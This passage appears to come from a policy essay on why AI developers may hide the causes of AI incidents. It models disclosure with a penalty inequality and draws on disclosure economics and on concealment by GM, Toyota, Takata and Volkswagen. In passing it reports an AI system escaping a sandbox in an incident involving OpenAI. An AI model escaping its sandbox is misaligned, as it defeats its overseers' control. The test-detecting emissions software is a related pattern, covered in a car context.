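which rearranges to

p ≥ (H − B) / (H − B + F)

Suppose H is $400 million and B is $100 million, so a successful lie saves $300 million. If F is $900 million, honesty pays once the chance of exposure reaches 300/1,200, or 25 percent. If F is $1 million, the chance has to reach 300/301, or about 99.7 percent. The $1 million case matters in practice because some AI incident laws cap their penalties at around that amount.

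| Added penalty (F) | Chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.7% |
| $100 million | 75% |
| $300 million | 50% |
| $900 million | 25% |
| $2.7 billion | 10% |

Under the same condition, a threatened penalty F can offset a saving H − B of at most F × p/(1 − p). At a 25 percent chance of exposure, each dollar of penalty offsets 33 cents of saving.

### Audiences that punish silence

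The most optimistic view is that developers already have enough reason to be candid, because customers and investors will assume the worst of a company that holds back. This view depends on B, the harm to a developer from giving a vague explanation, being nearly as large as H, the harm from giving a frank one. If it is, H − B is close to zero, and even a small chance of exposure is enough to make candor the better choice.

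The economic argument for voluntary disclosure is known as unraveling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent, but cannot lie. If the label says "at least six apples," a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Because buyers expect quality to be "the poorest possible consistent with his disclosure," the seller does best by disclosing the true number.

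In the clinic case, a statement that an engineer left a connection open is true but incomplete, like the "at least six apples" label. A skeptical customer would reason that a developer that had checked the training and found it sound would have said so. The customer would then treat the developer as if the training were at fault, so the developer would gain nothing by not mentioning the training.

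Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman facing a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism." Milgrom stated that the buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know," which is a demanding assumption. He also showed that when the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better. An incident form that asks for a short summary would put a developer in the salesman's position.

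Unraveling also depends on the seller being unable to lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that this requires antifraud laws strong enough to hold sellers to the truth. A developer that has traced a failure to training and then blames the network alone is lying, which the apple seller cannot do. The argument therefore applies best to silence and partial truths, and even then buyers must know that the seller has the information.

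Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their share price without changing future earnings. Smith explains the answer that became standard in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford notes. A manager may have no information and be unable to prove it. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no information, so managers with bad news can withhold it undetected.

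Suppose customers think the true cause of an incident would cost its developer anything from nothing to $400 million, with every figure equally likely, and they assume each silent developer is average for the silent group. If they are sure that every developer knows its cause, developers will speak up one after another. Those with mild causes speak first, which makes the remaining silent group look worse and gives those with the next mildest causes a reason to speak.

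But if one developer in four doesn't know the cause, the process stops partway. Developers whose causes would cost more than about $267 million stay silent, and customers treat every silent developer as though its cause cost that much, so a developer hiding a $400 million cause saves about $133 million. Even if only one in a hundred doesn't know, the worst 9 percent of causes remain hidden, and those are the ones other people most need to hear about.

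Smith doubts that ignorance explains silence about earnings, since a firm almost always knows something useful about its own. Ignorance is much more believable in AI. OpenAI began training another model before it had found out why its existing ones kept mentioning goblins, so a developer that says it is still investigating may well be telling the truth. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* describes one way outsiders can discover that a silent company was withholding information. If they learn some bad news on their own and the company then produces information showing that matters are not as bad as they feared, it evidently had that information before.

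A fixed cost of disclosure has a similar effect, according to Smith's notes. If any disclosure costs a developer an extra $50 million, whatever its content, developers with causes above $300 million stay silent even when everyone knows that they know the cause. Lawsuits impose this kind of cost. A customer can assume the worst and take its business elsewhere, but a plaintiff has to prove a case, and a jury can't normally award damages just because a company published a thin explanation. Silence may therefore still be the better legal strategy, however skeptical customers become.

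Real audiences may also be less skeptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, and the informed players predicted this accurately on average. Customers of an AI company get little such feedback, because they seldom learn what an incident report left out.

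Some people who work on AI incidents make a related case that doesn't depend on suspicious buyers. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argues that reporting lowers a company's legal risk. In court "companies must demonstrate they acted reasonably," and a company that shared incidents, learned from them and made improvements has "documented evidence of due diligence." If so, H is lower than company lawyers think. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, adds that security problems tend to become public eventually, which would mean p is already high. Neither trusts these incentives alone. Jeanmarie wants mandatory reports of the most serious events, and Colman favors a duty to disclose.

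In the same article, McGregor gives a reason to doubt that customers reward the candid company. He says that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Unraveling works only if people can tell the two companies apart.

### Protecting the honest report

A different group thinks that developers stay quiet because the law penalizes honesty too heavily, and that the remedy is to lower H. This view includes Wei and Heim's point that fines deter voluntary reports and McGregor's complaint about lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than "those that are less cooperative." They propose letting companies anonymize and pool their reports, so that governments can learn "without punishing anyone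 for proactively uncovering issues."

The two main legal tools are safe harbors and evidentiary protection. A safe harbor spares developers some penalty if they report promptly and truthfully. Evidentiary protection keeps the report, or the investigation behind it, from being used as evidence in a lawsuit. This would let engineers write the kind of frank, widely shared analysis for which Capital One lost legal protection.

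Jeanmarie claims that reporting reduces litigation risk. In Bloomberg Government's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reporting could instead invite lawsuits, and that a policy that did so would have little chance of becoming law. Both may be right, depending on the cause being reported. Reporting a near miss and fixing the fault probably improves a developer's position in court, but if a developer reports that its managers overrode a warning, it gives the plaintiff evidence that it knew of the risk, and no later diligence will remove that evidence.

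How much protection helps depends on the other terms, including the penalty, F. Suppose a new rule cuts H from $400 million to $200 million. If F is $900 million, the chance of exposure needed to make honesty cheaper than lying falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. If F is $1 million, it falls only from 99.7 percent to 99 percent. With a $1 million penalty and a 25 percent chance of exposure, protection would have to shrink the gap between H and B to about $333,000. In effect, the honest report would have to cost no more than the lie.

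Protection works much better if a company loses it by lying. A developer caught in a false report would then pay the full $400 million plus F, while an honest one pays $200 million. Even with F at $1 million, honesty pays once the chance of exposure reaches 100/301, or about 33 percent, so the threat of losing the protection largely replaces a large fine. But the condition has little effect unless somebody can show that the report was false.

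The usual objection is that protection lowers what a developer pays for carelessness. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) argues that a firm should expect to pay the full social cost of the harm its activities cause, because otherwise it will produce too much of a dangerous product and sell it at too low a price. If a rule lowers H by reducing what injured patients can recover, they lose compensation so that the developer will be candid. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but leave the developer liable. The patients would then have to prove the cause without the best available account of it.

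Lawmakers have tried this trade before. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had given companies some legal privilege for their own environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman judged that these privileges, as written, gave companies too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

### Making concealment cost more

Supporters of enforcement would leave H alone and raise p and F. Their case requires only that a company expect to lose by lying, not that companies be generous or customers shrewd.

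*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how people who have caused harm decide whether to confess. Those who confess pay a fixed sanction, r. Those who keep quiet are examined with probability p and, if found out, pay a larger sanction, s. People confess when r ≤ ps. If s is $1.3 billion and p is 25 percent, a company will confess as long as r is at most $325 million, which is 75 percent less than s.

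Such a large discount does not weaken deterrence. The company expects to pay $325 million whether it confesses or not, so it has the same reason to avoid the harm. The authority also saves the cost of examining everyone who comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought that in practice incentives to report "frequently seem weak," because the discount is modest even when most violators would escape. They added that people may stay silent because they underestimate the sanction or the chance of detection, or do not realize that they have done anything reportable.

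A developer's temptation is usually to admit the incident and name a cheaper cause, and Kaplow and Shavell's model covers this as well. In a version with several harmful acts of differing seriousness, people tell the truth when the saving from claiming a milder act is no more than the expected extra sanction for lying:

r(true act) − r(claimed act) ≤ p × [s − r(claimed act)]

This is the honesty condition again, with H as the sanction for the true act, B for the claimed one, and H + F for a liar. It also determines what share of each kind of report a regulator has to examine. With H at $400 million and s at $1.3 billion, the regulator has to examine 25 percent of the reports that would bring a $100 million sanction, about 14 percent of those that would bring $250 million, and none of those that admit the $400 million cause. Mild explanations need the most checking because a company hiding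 a worse cause would file one.

Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the authorities already have, the more a confession should reduce the penalty. A developer that explains a training fault before anyone suspects it should get more credit than one that explains it after a subpoena.

American prosecutors already offer bargains of this kind to companies in general. Arlen and Kahan write in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that firms that report detected wrongdoing, cooperate with federal authorities and meet related duties generally avoid formal conviction and pay less. But a regulator can forgive only the part of the cost that it imposes. If $350 million of the developer's $400 million cost would come from private damages and lost sales, even a complete amnesty can reduce H by at most $50 million.

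Tougher laws also don't necessarily discourage lying. Suppose legislators double every penalty for the underlying harm but leave F at $900 million. H becomes $800 million and B becomes $200 million, so the required chance of exposure rises from 25 percent to 40 percent. Developers may take more care, but they have more reason to file a false report when something does go wrong. A legislature that wants honest explanations has to penalize concealment as well as harm.

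High penalties also work only if agencies are willing to impose them. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen says most economists would see no need for corporate criminal liability if a civil fine could achieve the same result. She would keep it because of the danger that companies and their political allies will capture the regulators, and she points to pressure in Congress for less intense enforcement. A company that expects such pressure to succeed will estimate both p and F to be lower than the statutes suggest.

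### The incentive not to investigate

Higher penalties for hiding a known cause give a company a reason not to look for the cause. The developer in the clinic case could respond by not examining its training.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) describes the underlying problem. A firm that polices itself prevents some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers more of the wrongdoing that remains, and the law then holds it liable for what it uncovered. This added liability can exceed the liability the firm avoids through prevention.

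Suppose a developer's systems have ten hidden faults a year, and each does $40 million of harm to other people. Outsiders trace only one in ten, so the developer expects to pay for one, or $40 million. It then hires a team to investigate its training. The team cuts the number of faults to five, but its records let plaintiffs trace half of those. The harm falls from $400 million to $200 million, but the developer's expected bill rises from $40 million to $100 million, not counting the cost of the team.

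Arlen and Kraakman concluded that strict liability alone encourages prevention well but investigation badly. A rule that excuses any firm that met its duties encourages investigation but weakens prevention, because the firm no longer pays for all the harm it does. They proposed combining the two, so that a firm faces a high penalty by default and a lower one if it has monitored, investigated and reported as the law requires. The lower penalty is still substantial, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection.

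In the example, a developer with an investigating team would pay $40 million ÷ 0.5, or $80 million, for each fault that came to light. It would expect to pay $200 million in all, which equals the harm it caused. To make the team worth having, the penalty for a developer without one would have to exceed $200 million per traced fault, plus the team's cost. Regulators would also have to be able to tell a real investigation from a sham one. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongs by employees, though they thought the basic structure would also suit unintentional harm where strict liability applies.

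The combined rule can also make a company's promise to investigate believable. Employees may doubt that the company will investigate after something has gone wrong, when doing so can only hurt it. They have reason to believe the promise if skipping the investigation would hurt the company more.

Steven Shavell separately studied how the law affects what people choose to learn about risks. If a company always pays for the harm it causes, it has reason to investigate risks, because what it learns helps it avoid harm and cannot increase its liability. Arlen's problem arises when outsiders can trace only some of the harm to the company and the company's own investigation helps them trace more.

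Shavell also considered sellers who can pay to learn a product's quality before they sell it. If a product is equally likely to be worth $100 or $40, a seller that must disclose what it learns gets $70 on average. A seller that never tests also gets $70, so testing wastes money. If silence is allowed, a seller that tests can announce good results and withhold bad ones, so testing may be profitable. A duty to disclose can therefore discourage sellers from testing, which leaves both sellers and buyers knowing less about the product.

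The result is weaker for AI, since a developer that understands a fault can often repair it and sell a better product. It is strongest for faults that are expensive to fix. Arnold and Llerena find the same problem in the design of AI rules. A company that has to report only what turns up in a risk assessment has a reason to do a poor assessment, or none, if there is no minimum standard for it.

### Giving the inquiry to somebody else

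If a developer has reasons both to hide a cause and to avoid finding it, one response is to stop relying on the developer. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) studied reporting in health care, transportation and cybersecurity. They propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, and creating a new agency for the most serious cases. After a significant AI incident, they write, "an independent board should investigate the root cause" and recommend changes based on the evidence. Their model is transportation, where investigative boards already do this. They found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

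This view relies on p. If a board investigates every serious incident and finds the true cause 80 percent of the time, an added penalty of $75 million is enough to make honesty the more profitable choice in the worked example. The board may also make developers' honesty a less urgent question, because the public gets an account of the cause whatever the developer publishes. A developer can also no longer protect itself by declining to investigate, since the board will investigate anyway.

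However, the board's success rate depends partly on the company it is investigating. A training run leaves no wreckage, so investigators need logs, reward records, staff messages and perhaps the model itself. The developer decides what to record and how long to keep it, unless the law does. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's cooperation, but their agreed scope excluded the events of May and June. A fully independent investigation is one in which the investigated company does not control the scope, evidence or published text.

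Arnold and Llerena favor giving authorities investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event. They also think third-party auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident such as the one at Hugging Face. Their open questions about that incident include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the researchers' prompts and incentives had been, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. An outside technical expert could probably answer the question about the sandbox by examining the machines. Finding out about earlier incidents requires access to people and their messages, and therefore legal powers as well as expertise.

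Most of these writers accept more than one of the four views. Arnold and Llerena want both confidentiality for reports and powers of investigation, and Arlen and Kraakman's combined rule sets lower penalties for companies that do their duty and severe ones for those that don't. Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate reporting systems. The choice is mostly which measure to put first and how much to spend on it.

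### Where the inequality breaks down

The model treats a developer as a single person with a single financial interest, but the people who decide what an incident report contains have their own jobs and reputations to protect. In the clinic case, a manager who overrode the researcher's warning may lose their career if the report mentions it. If the company conceals the warning and the truth emerges years later, shareholders pay the $900 million, and the manager may have left by then. Honesty would benefit the company at a 25 percent chance of exposure, but it might not benefit the manager at any plausible chance of exposure.

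Arlen and Kraakman recognize this problem in large public companies, where managers bear much of the burden of policing but don't directly bear the firm's expected liability. They argue that the problem makes every form of corporate liability less effective without changing which form is best. They would add incentives for individuals, such as liability for supervisors or rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. The problem is probably worse for incident reports than they suggest, because the managers with the most to lose may also approve the text.

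Self-interest can also favor honesty. Engineers may care more about their standing with other engineers than about the company's legal position, and some will refuse to sign a false account. Their refusal makes it harder for the company to lie, in a way that no statute provides for.

The inequality also assumes that the developer knows the true cause. Suppose its investigators think it 60 percent likely that training contributed to the failure and can't settle the question. A report that left training out would be misleading, but this would be hard to prove, so p and F are both low. The honest course is to publish the suspicion along with the doubt, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote only the suspicion. Uncertainty therefore makes it safer to conceal a suspected cause and harder to reward disclosing it, even when everyone involved means well.

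Finally, the model includes only the downsides of candor. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had a fair chance of keeping quiet, though a simple reading of the inequality implies it should have said nothing. Perhaps it expected disclosure to do it little harm, since two of the victims had not noticed. It may also have expected to gain trust from customers, regulators or its own staff, or have thought disclosure was right. Any such benefit reduces H, but outsiders can't easily estimate it, and it may shrink when the cause is more embarrassing.

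### Five questions of fact

The four views differ less in their logic than in what they assume about companies, and evidence can test most of those assumptions.

1. **Do companies know the causes they hide?** If they do, a larger penalty for lying or better protection for honesty gives them a reason to speak. If they have mostly avoided finding out, neither will produce a cause that nobody has looked for, and the case for a duty to investigate, or for an outside board, becomes much stronger.
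2. **Can routine data expose a cause that a company does not state?** Regulators could then raise p without proving bad faith first, by collecting complaints and failure records from everyone. Counts of failures might reveal that something is wrong without revealing why.
3. **Do insiders speak in time?** Delay weakens the threat of exposure. If the truth takes five years to emerge and the company discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the required chance of exposure in the main example rises from 25 percent to about 40 percent. In those five years, other developers can also repeat the mistake.
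4. **Does legal protection buy truth?** People may report more incidents once they feel safe and still blame the cheapest cause. Advocates of protection need evidence that the reports become more accurate as well as more numerous.
5. **Can outsiders check a stated cause?** An independent board obviously needs to, but so does a regulator that wants to punish a false report or withdraw a liar's protection. Customers need at least some way to find out that a company misled them before they can punish it. If nobody outside the developer can distinguish a training fault from a badly configured network, p stays low under any of the four approaches.

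## Do firms hide causes they know, or fail to learn them? Four automotive cases

Researchers can more easily study whether companies know the causes they hide by looking at carmakers than at AI developers, because US prosecutors have made several carmakers admit, with dates, what their staff knew and what they told the government. A carmaker that identifies a safety defect has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and the report normally leads to a recall. Recalls are expensive and attract lawsuits, so reporting a safety defect hurts a carmaker much as reporting a training fault would hurt an AI developer.

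A company can keep a cause from its regulator through calculated concealment, in which people who know the cause decide to withhold it. It can also do so through organizational concealment, in which employees each know some of the facts, but nobody puts them together or the conclusion never reaches anyone who will report it. Heavier penalties for lying mainly deter calculated concealment.

### General Motors: ten years of not understanding

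The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock it out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, cut the power assistance for steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. The company admitted most of what follows in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

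The engineer in charge of the switch knew in early 2002, before any of the cars went on sale, that it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Fixing it risked delay, extra cost and problems with other components. He wrote to the supplier that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told it to carry on.

Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported cars that shut off while moving. GM opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 because no fix was "an acceptable business case." One of the rejected fixes, a different key head, would have cost less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but his colleagues disagreed.

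In 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He presented his findings in Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*. According to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, GM classed the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue. A repair for convenience had to justify its cost, while a safety defect required a recall whatever the cost. Some GM employees had understood since 2001 that the airbags lost power when the ignition did, but the engineers who classed the stalls as a convenience issue had not made the connection.

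In April 2006 the switch engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars and, against GM's normal practice, kept the old part number. Nobody could tell a sound switch from a defective one without taking it apart. When investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped at about the 2008 model year, they couldn't explain why, since the part was apparently the same. A few engineers knew about the change, and one had recorded it in a March 2007 note on another matter, but the investigators didn't learn of the change until 2013.

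Outsiders needed less time to identify the problem. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer who examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers had died wrote that the ignition seemed to have been in the accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying." Two months later Indiana University researchers reached the same conclusion about that crash and cited GM's bulletin to dealers about the switch. That spring NHTSA asked GM how many airbags had failed. GM started a list of such crashes, but its product investigation group did not follow up.

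Valukas blamed the organization for much of this. The switch went through so many committees that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable," he wrote, as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Staff called the habit of agreeing to a plan and then doing nothing the "GM nod," according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Several employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings, which Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* links to worries about legal consequences. If so, fear of creating a record that plaintiffs could use also made it harder for GM to work out what was wrong.

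Some of what GM did before 2012 was deliberate concealment rather than confusion. In 2005 the senior manager of the product investigation group had the word "stall" removed from a bulletin to dealers, although he knew that customers would use it. He did this to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, but it also meant that dealers searching for "stall" would not find the bulletin. In total, about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin recommended. He was hiding a symptom that GM had decided was not a safety problem, which is different from hiding a known cause of death.

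The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges." It said he had left out evidence that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect, and had not considered the early warning reports of deaths and injuries that GM had handled since 2004. Valukas did have a conflict of interest, since GM chose him and in 2015 prosecutors addressed their settlement with the company to him and two colleagues as its lawyers. But the facts GM admitted to prosecutors support him on the main point, that the people who dismissed the problem in 2005 seem not to have realized it affected the airbags.

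### Twenty months of knowing silence

In the spring of 2012, GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault in wrecked Cobalts. One of them noticed that a key took little effort to turn, and the group bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force. The next day, an electrical engineer reported that the ignition switch was probably the root cause. By May 22, the group had confirmed the switch's low turning force with proper equipment. GM told NHTSA about the defect in February 2014, about 20 months later.

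During those months the responsible staff met at long intervals. An executive who oversaw some of the meetings later said that GM already knew the root cause and was using them to choose the best remedy and set the exact scope of the recall. Some participants also wanted a "complete root cause" to give NHTSA, explaining why only the older cars failed. They did not know about the 2006 part change that accounted for the difference, and the engineer who had made it denied to the investigator that there had been any relevant change.

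He denied it again under oath in April 2013, when a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a fatal Georgia crash showed him X-rays of an old switch and a new one. The next day, he took two switches apart and saw that the lawyer was right. He has said he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to let the legal department handle it.

GM then hired an outside expert on the switch for the Georgia lawsuit. GM's own investigator paused his work and took no part in meetings with the expert until the company had settled the case. Doing the analysis for the lawsuit may have helped keep it from plaintiffs, but also kept it from the people responsible for starting a recall. Prosecutors later appointed a monitor and told him to check whether GM was sharing engineering analyses from lawsuits with those responsible for recall decisions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United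 States v. General Motors Company*.

In July 2013 GM's outside lawyers warned that a Georgia jury would probably find the switch defective and that the plaintiffs could argue GM had "essentially" done nothing for nine years. GM settled for $5 million. The switch entered the formal recall process on November 5. Two days later GM staff told NHTSA that decisions in that process took 13 days on average. GM took almost three months to decide on this one. In the period before GM disclosed the defect, its dealers sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch, under a GM certificate covering the ignition system. The fifteenth death that GM acknowledges also occurred in that period.

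General Motors announced in *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014) that Valukas had found "no conspiracy or cover-up." Fifteen months later, it consented to a criminal charge of scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA. Both descriptions are partly true. Nobody appears to have ordered anyone to hide the faulty switch, but by the summer of 2012 GM's safety director, one of its lawyers and several engineers knew enough that GM had to report the defect, and each of them let the next meeting pass without acting.

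### Toyota: a true cause used to hide another

Unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles had two mechanical causes, but for several months the company told the public about only one. A loose or badly fitting rubber floor mat could trap the accelerator when the driver pressed it to the floor. A plastic used in one supplier's pedals could also make the accelerator stick partway down. Toyota's admissions are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*.

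Toyota began concealing the mat problem in 2007, when NHTSA was investigating a Lexus model. Toyota's tests found that several models left too little room between the pressed pedal and the floor, which made it more likely that a mat would trap the pedal. The company kept those results from NHTSA and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats and no cars. In an internal email, it celebrated avoiding "upwards of $100 million + in unnecessary costs." In August 2009, a Lexus with the wrong mat crashed near San Diego, killing all four people inside. Toyota then agreed to recall eight models.

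By then Toyota also knew about the sticking pedal. Customers in Europe had complained of "uncontrolled acceleration," and in the spring of 2009 Toyota began changing the pedals in new cars there. In September a manager in California gave executives a list of three confirmed types of unintended acceleration in North America, including the sticking pedal. On September 17 Toyota reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car.

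On October 5 Toyota ordered its pedal supplier to make the first of the same changes for the United States, but it cancelled the order on October 21. Managers passed on the cancellation orally and told staff to put nothing in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out about the pedal. Toyota kept fitting pedals it knew could stick. In December it reissued the order as a "minor" change, which let the part keep its old number and factories use up the old pedals first.

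In November the leaders of Toyota's recall group decided that if they disclosed anything to NHTSA, they would say that there had been some reports, that Toyota had made no findings about them, and that its investigation had only just begun. This was a false claim of ignorance, which is how a company can hide bad news in Dye's theory. Toyota gave NHTSA a few field reports about the pedal without mentioning what it had learned in Europe.

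On December 10 Toyota told the public it was "highly confident that we have addressed the root cause of unwanted acceleration." A pedal trapped by a floor mat was a real cause, and it had killed the family near San Diego. But the statement was misleading about the sticking pedal, and even about the mats, because Toyota had not recalled the Corolla. The Corolla's fully pressed pedal had no clearance from the floor, and one of Toyota's engineers had put the car among the three worst models.

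The concealment also held back repairs. On November 26 the recall group forbade mat-related design improvements in North American models outside the recall unless a full redesign was already under way. It reasoned that people might take an improvement as a sign that Toyota had "admitted having defective vehicles." Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars using such improvements in court to prove a defect, but it would not have stopped NHTSA from asking why Toyota had made them.

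Toyota disclosed the design changes under pressure from the press. In January 2010 a news outlet was preparing a story about an Avalon that had accelerated by itself three times, and on January 16 Toyota told NHTSA about the changes. It recalled the pedals on January 21. It then told the public, NHTSA and Congress that it had first heard of the American problem in October 2009 and had fixed it within 90 days, although it had received reports that August. It corrected its account in March. After seeing the original European reports that January, one employee reportedly exclaimed, "Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told," but no one went to jail.

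GM's staff drifted into silence, but Toyota's concealed the cause deliberately. They knew what it was, met to decide what to say, and altered the paperwork to match. The concealment also became harder to abandon. When NHTSA asked Toyota in January to add the Corolla to the mat recall, a leader of the recall group said it was better simply to agree than to announce a new finding, because NHTSA might ask why Toyota hadn't reported the problem the last time. In the terms of the honesty condition, each false statement raised H, what Toyota stood to lose by making the next honest one.

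### The software dispute

Many owners blamed the electronics that had replaced the cable between accelerator and engine, rather than the mats or pedals. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate. Toyota gave them unrestricted access to the design and the source code, which had more than 280,000 lines. The engineers also tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They identified two theoretical ways the electronics could open the throttle without leaving a fault code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors, and the other required a software malfunction that the backup system failed to catch.

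NASA's engineers found no evidence that either had caused the large accelerations in owners' complaints. They wrote that the lack of evidence "does not mean it could not occur," but that the electronics did not appear to be a likely cause. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful, telling reporters that there was "no electronic-based cause" and adding "Period," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

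In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, in an accident that badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that a critical task in the engine software had probably stopped running. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard," according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Toyota said it strongly disagreed with the verdict but settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages. The Los Angeles Times article *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) notes that the verdict was split and that Toyota had won three earlier trials, none of which involved Barr's software theory.

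The experts have continued to disagree. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says that NASA failed to find the specific defects and adds, "We did." Philip Koopman, another of the plaintiffs' experts, argues in slides from a talk on the case (Koopman, 2014) that NASA had little time and limited information. He adds that a system able to command full throttle by mistake is unsafe whether or not anyone has found the bug. Cummings, an engineer who reviewed the trial materials for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), calls Barr's theory flawed and not credible. He discloses that carmakers have hired his company since that review.

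The disagreement is partly about what counts as proof. NASA looked for a fault it could demonstrate and match to complaints, Koopman asked whether the design was safe, and the jury had to decide only what was more likely than not in one crash. On this evidence, a software cause is possible but unproven, so Toyota's denial was not misreporting unless the company had contrary evidence that has never come out. The prosecutors based their case against Toyota on the mats and the pedals, and Toyota's own documents showed what it knew about them.

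### Takata: false data before the first accident

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas. Some burst and sprayed metal fragments into the car, killing more than two dozen people in the United States. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in early 2017 and admitted that from about 2000 to 2015 it had given carmakers false test data. Its staff knew that inflators had failed tests, and they changed or left out the results.

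People at Takata who knew the data were false did not necessarily know why inflators would burst ten years later. Takata at first blamed the ruptures on production mistakes at particular factories, and Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. Accidents continued in cars the early recalls had missed. Investigators working for a group of carmakers eventually traced the main problem to the propellant, ammonium nitrate. It broke down after years of heat and moisture in inflators that let moisture in and had no drying agent. The fault was in the design and affected tens of millions of inflators.

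Takata is a mixed case. It falsified the data deliberately, but it may have given the wrong cause partly out of ignorance. The two are connected, because carmakers would have had reason to investigate years earlier if they had seen the real results. In 2015 Takata also admitted to NHTSA that it had failed to report the defect in time and had given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information.

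### Volkswagen: a false explanation for a deliberate feature

Volkswagen had no root cause to discover, because its engineers had written the software that caused the excess emissions. From about 2006, they developed a program that recognized official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the diesel engines emitted far more nitrogen oxides than US law allowed.

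In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road and published results that didn't match the official tests. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen why. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. Volkswagen later admitted in its guilty plea that the update also made the cars' software better at recognizing when it was being tested.

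California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company adequately explained the excess emissions. In August 2015 an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told California officials the truth, and on September 3 the company formally admitted what the software did. The threat to the next year's sales probably did more than any fine to bring about the admission, because Volkswagen stood to lose money for failing to explain the emissions, even before anyone had proved that it lied.

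This case is the clearest example of calculated concealment among the four, but it is also the least like an AI incident, because the cars did what their makers intended. It still shows that expert regulators can spend over a year on false technical explanations when only the company understands the code.

### What concealment saved and what it cost

| Company | Settlement with US prosecutors | Other costs | People charged in the US |
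|---|---|---|---|
| GM | $900 million | A victims' fund that had paid hundreds of millions by 2015 | None |
| Toyota | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion for recalls, $1.6 billion for owners, over $66 million in NHTSA penalties | None |
| Takata | $1 billion, of which only $25 million was a fine | Bankruptcy in June 2017 | Three executives, who stayed in Japan |
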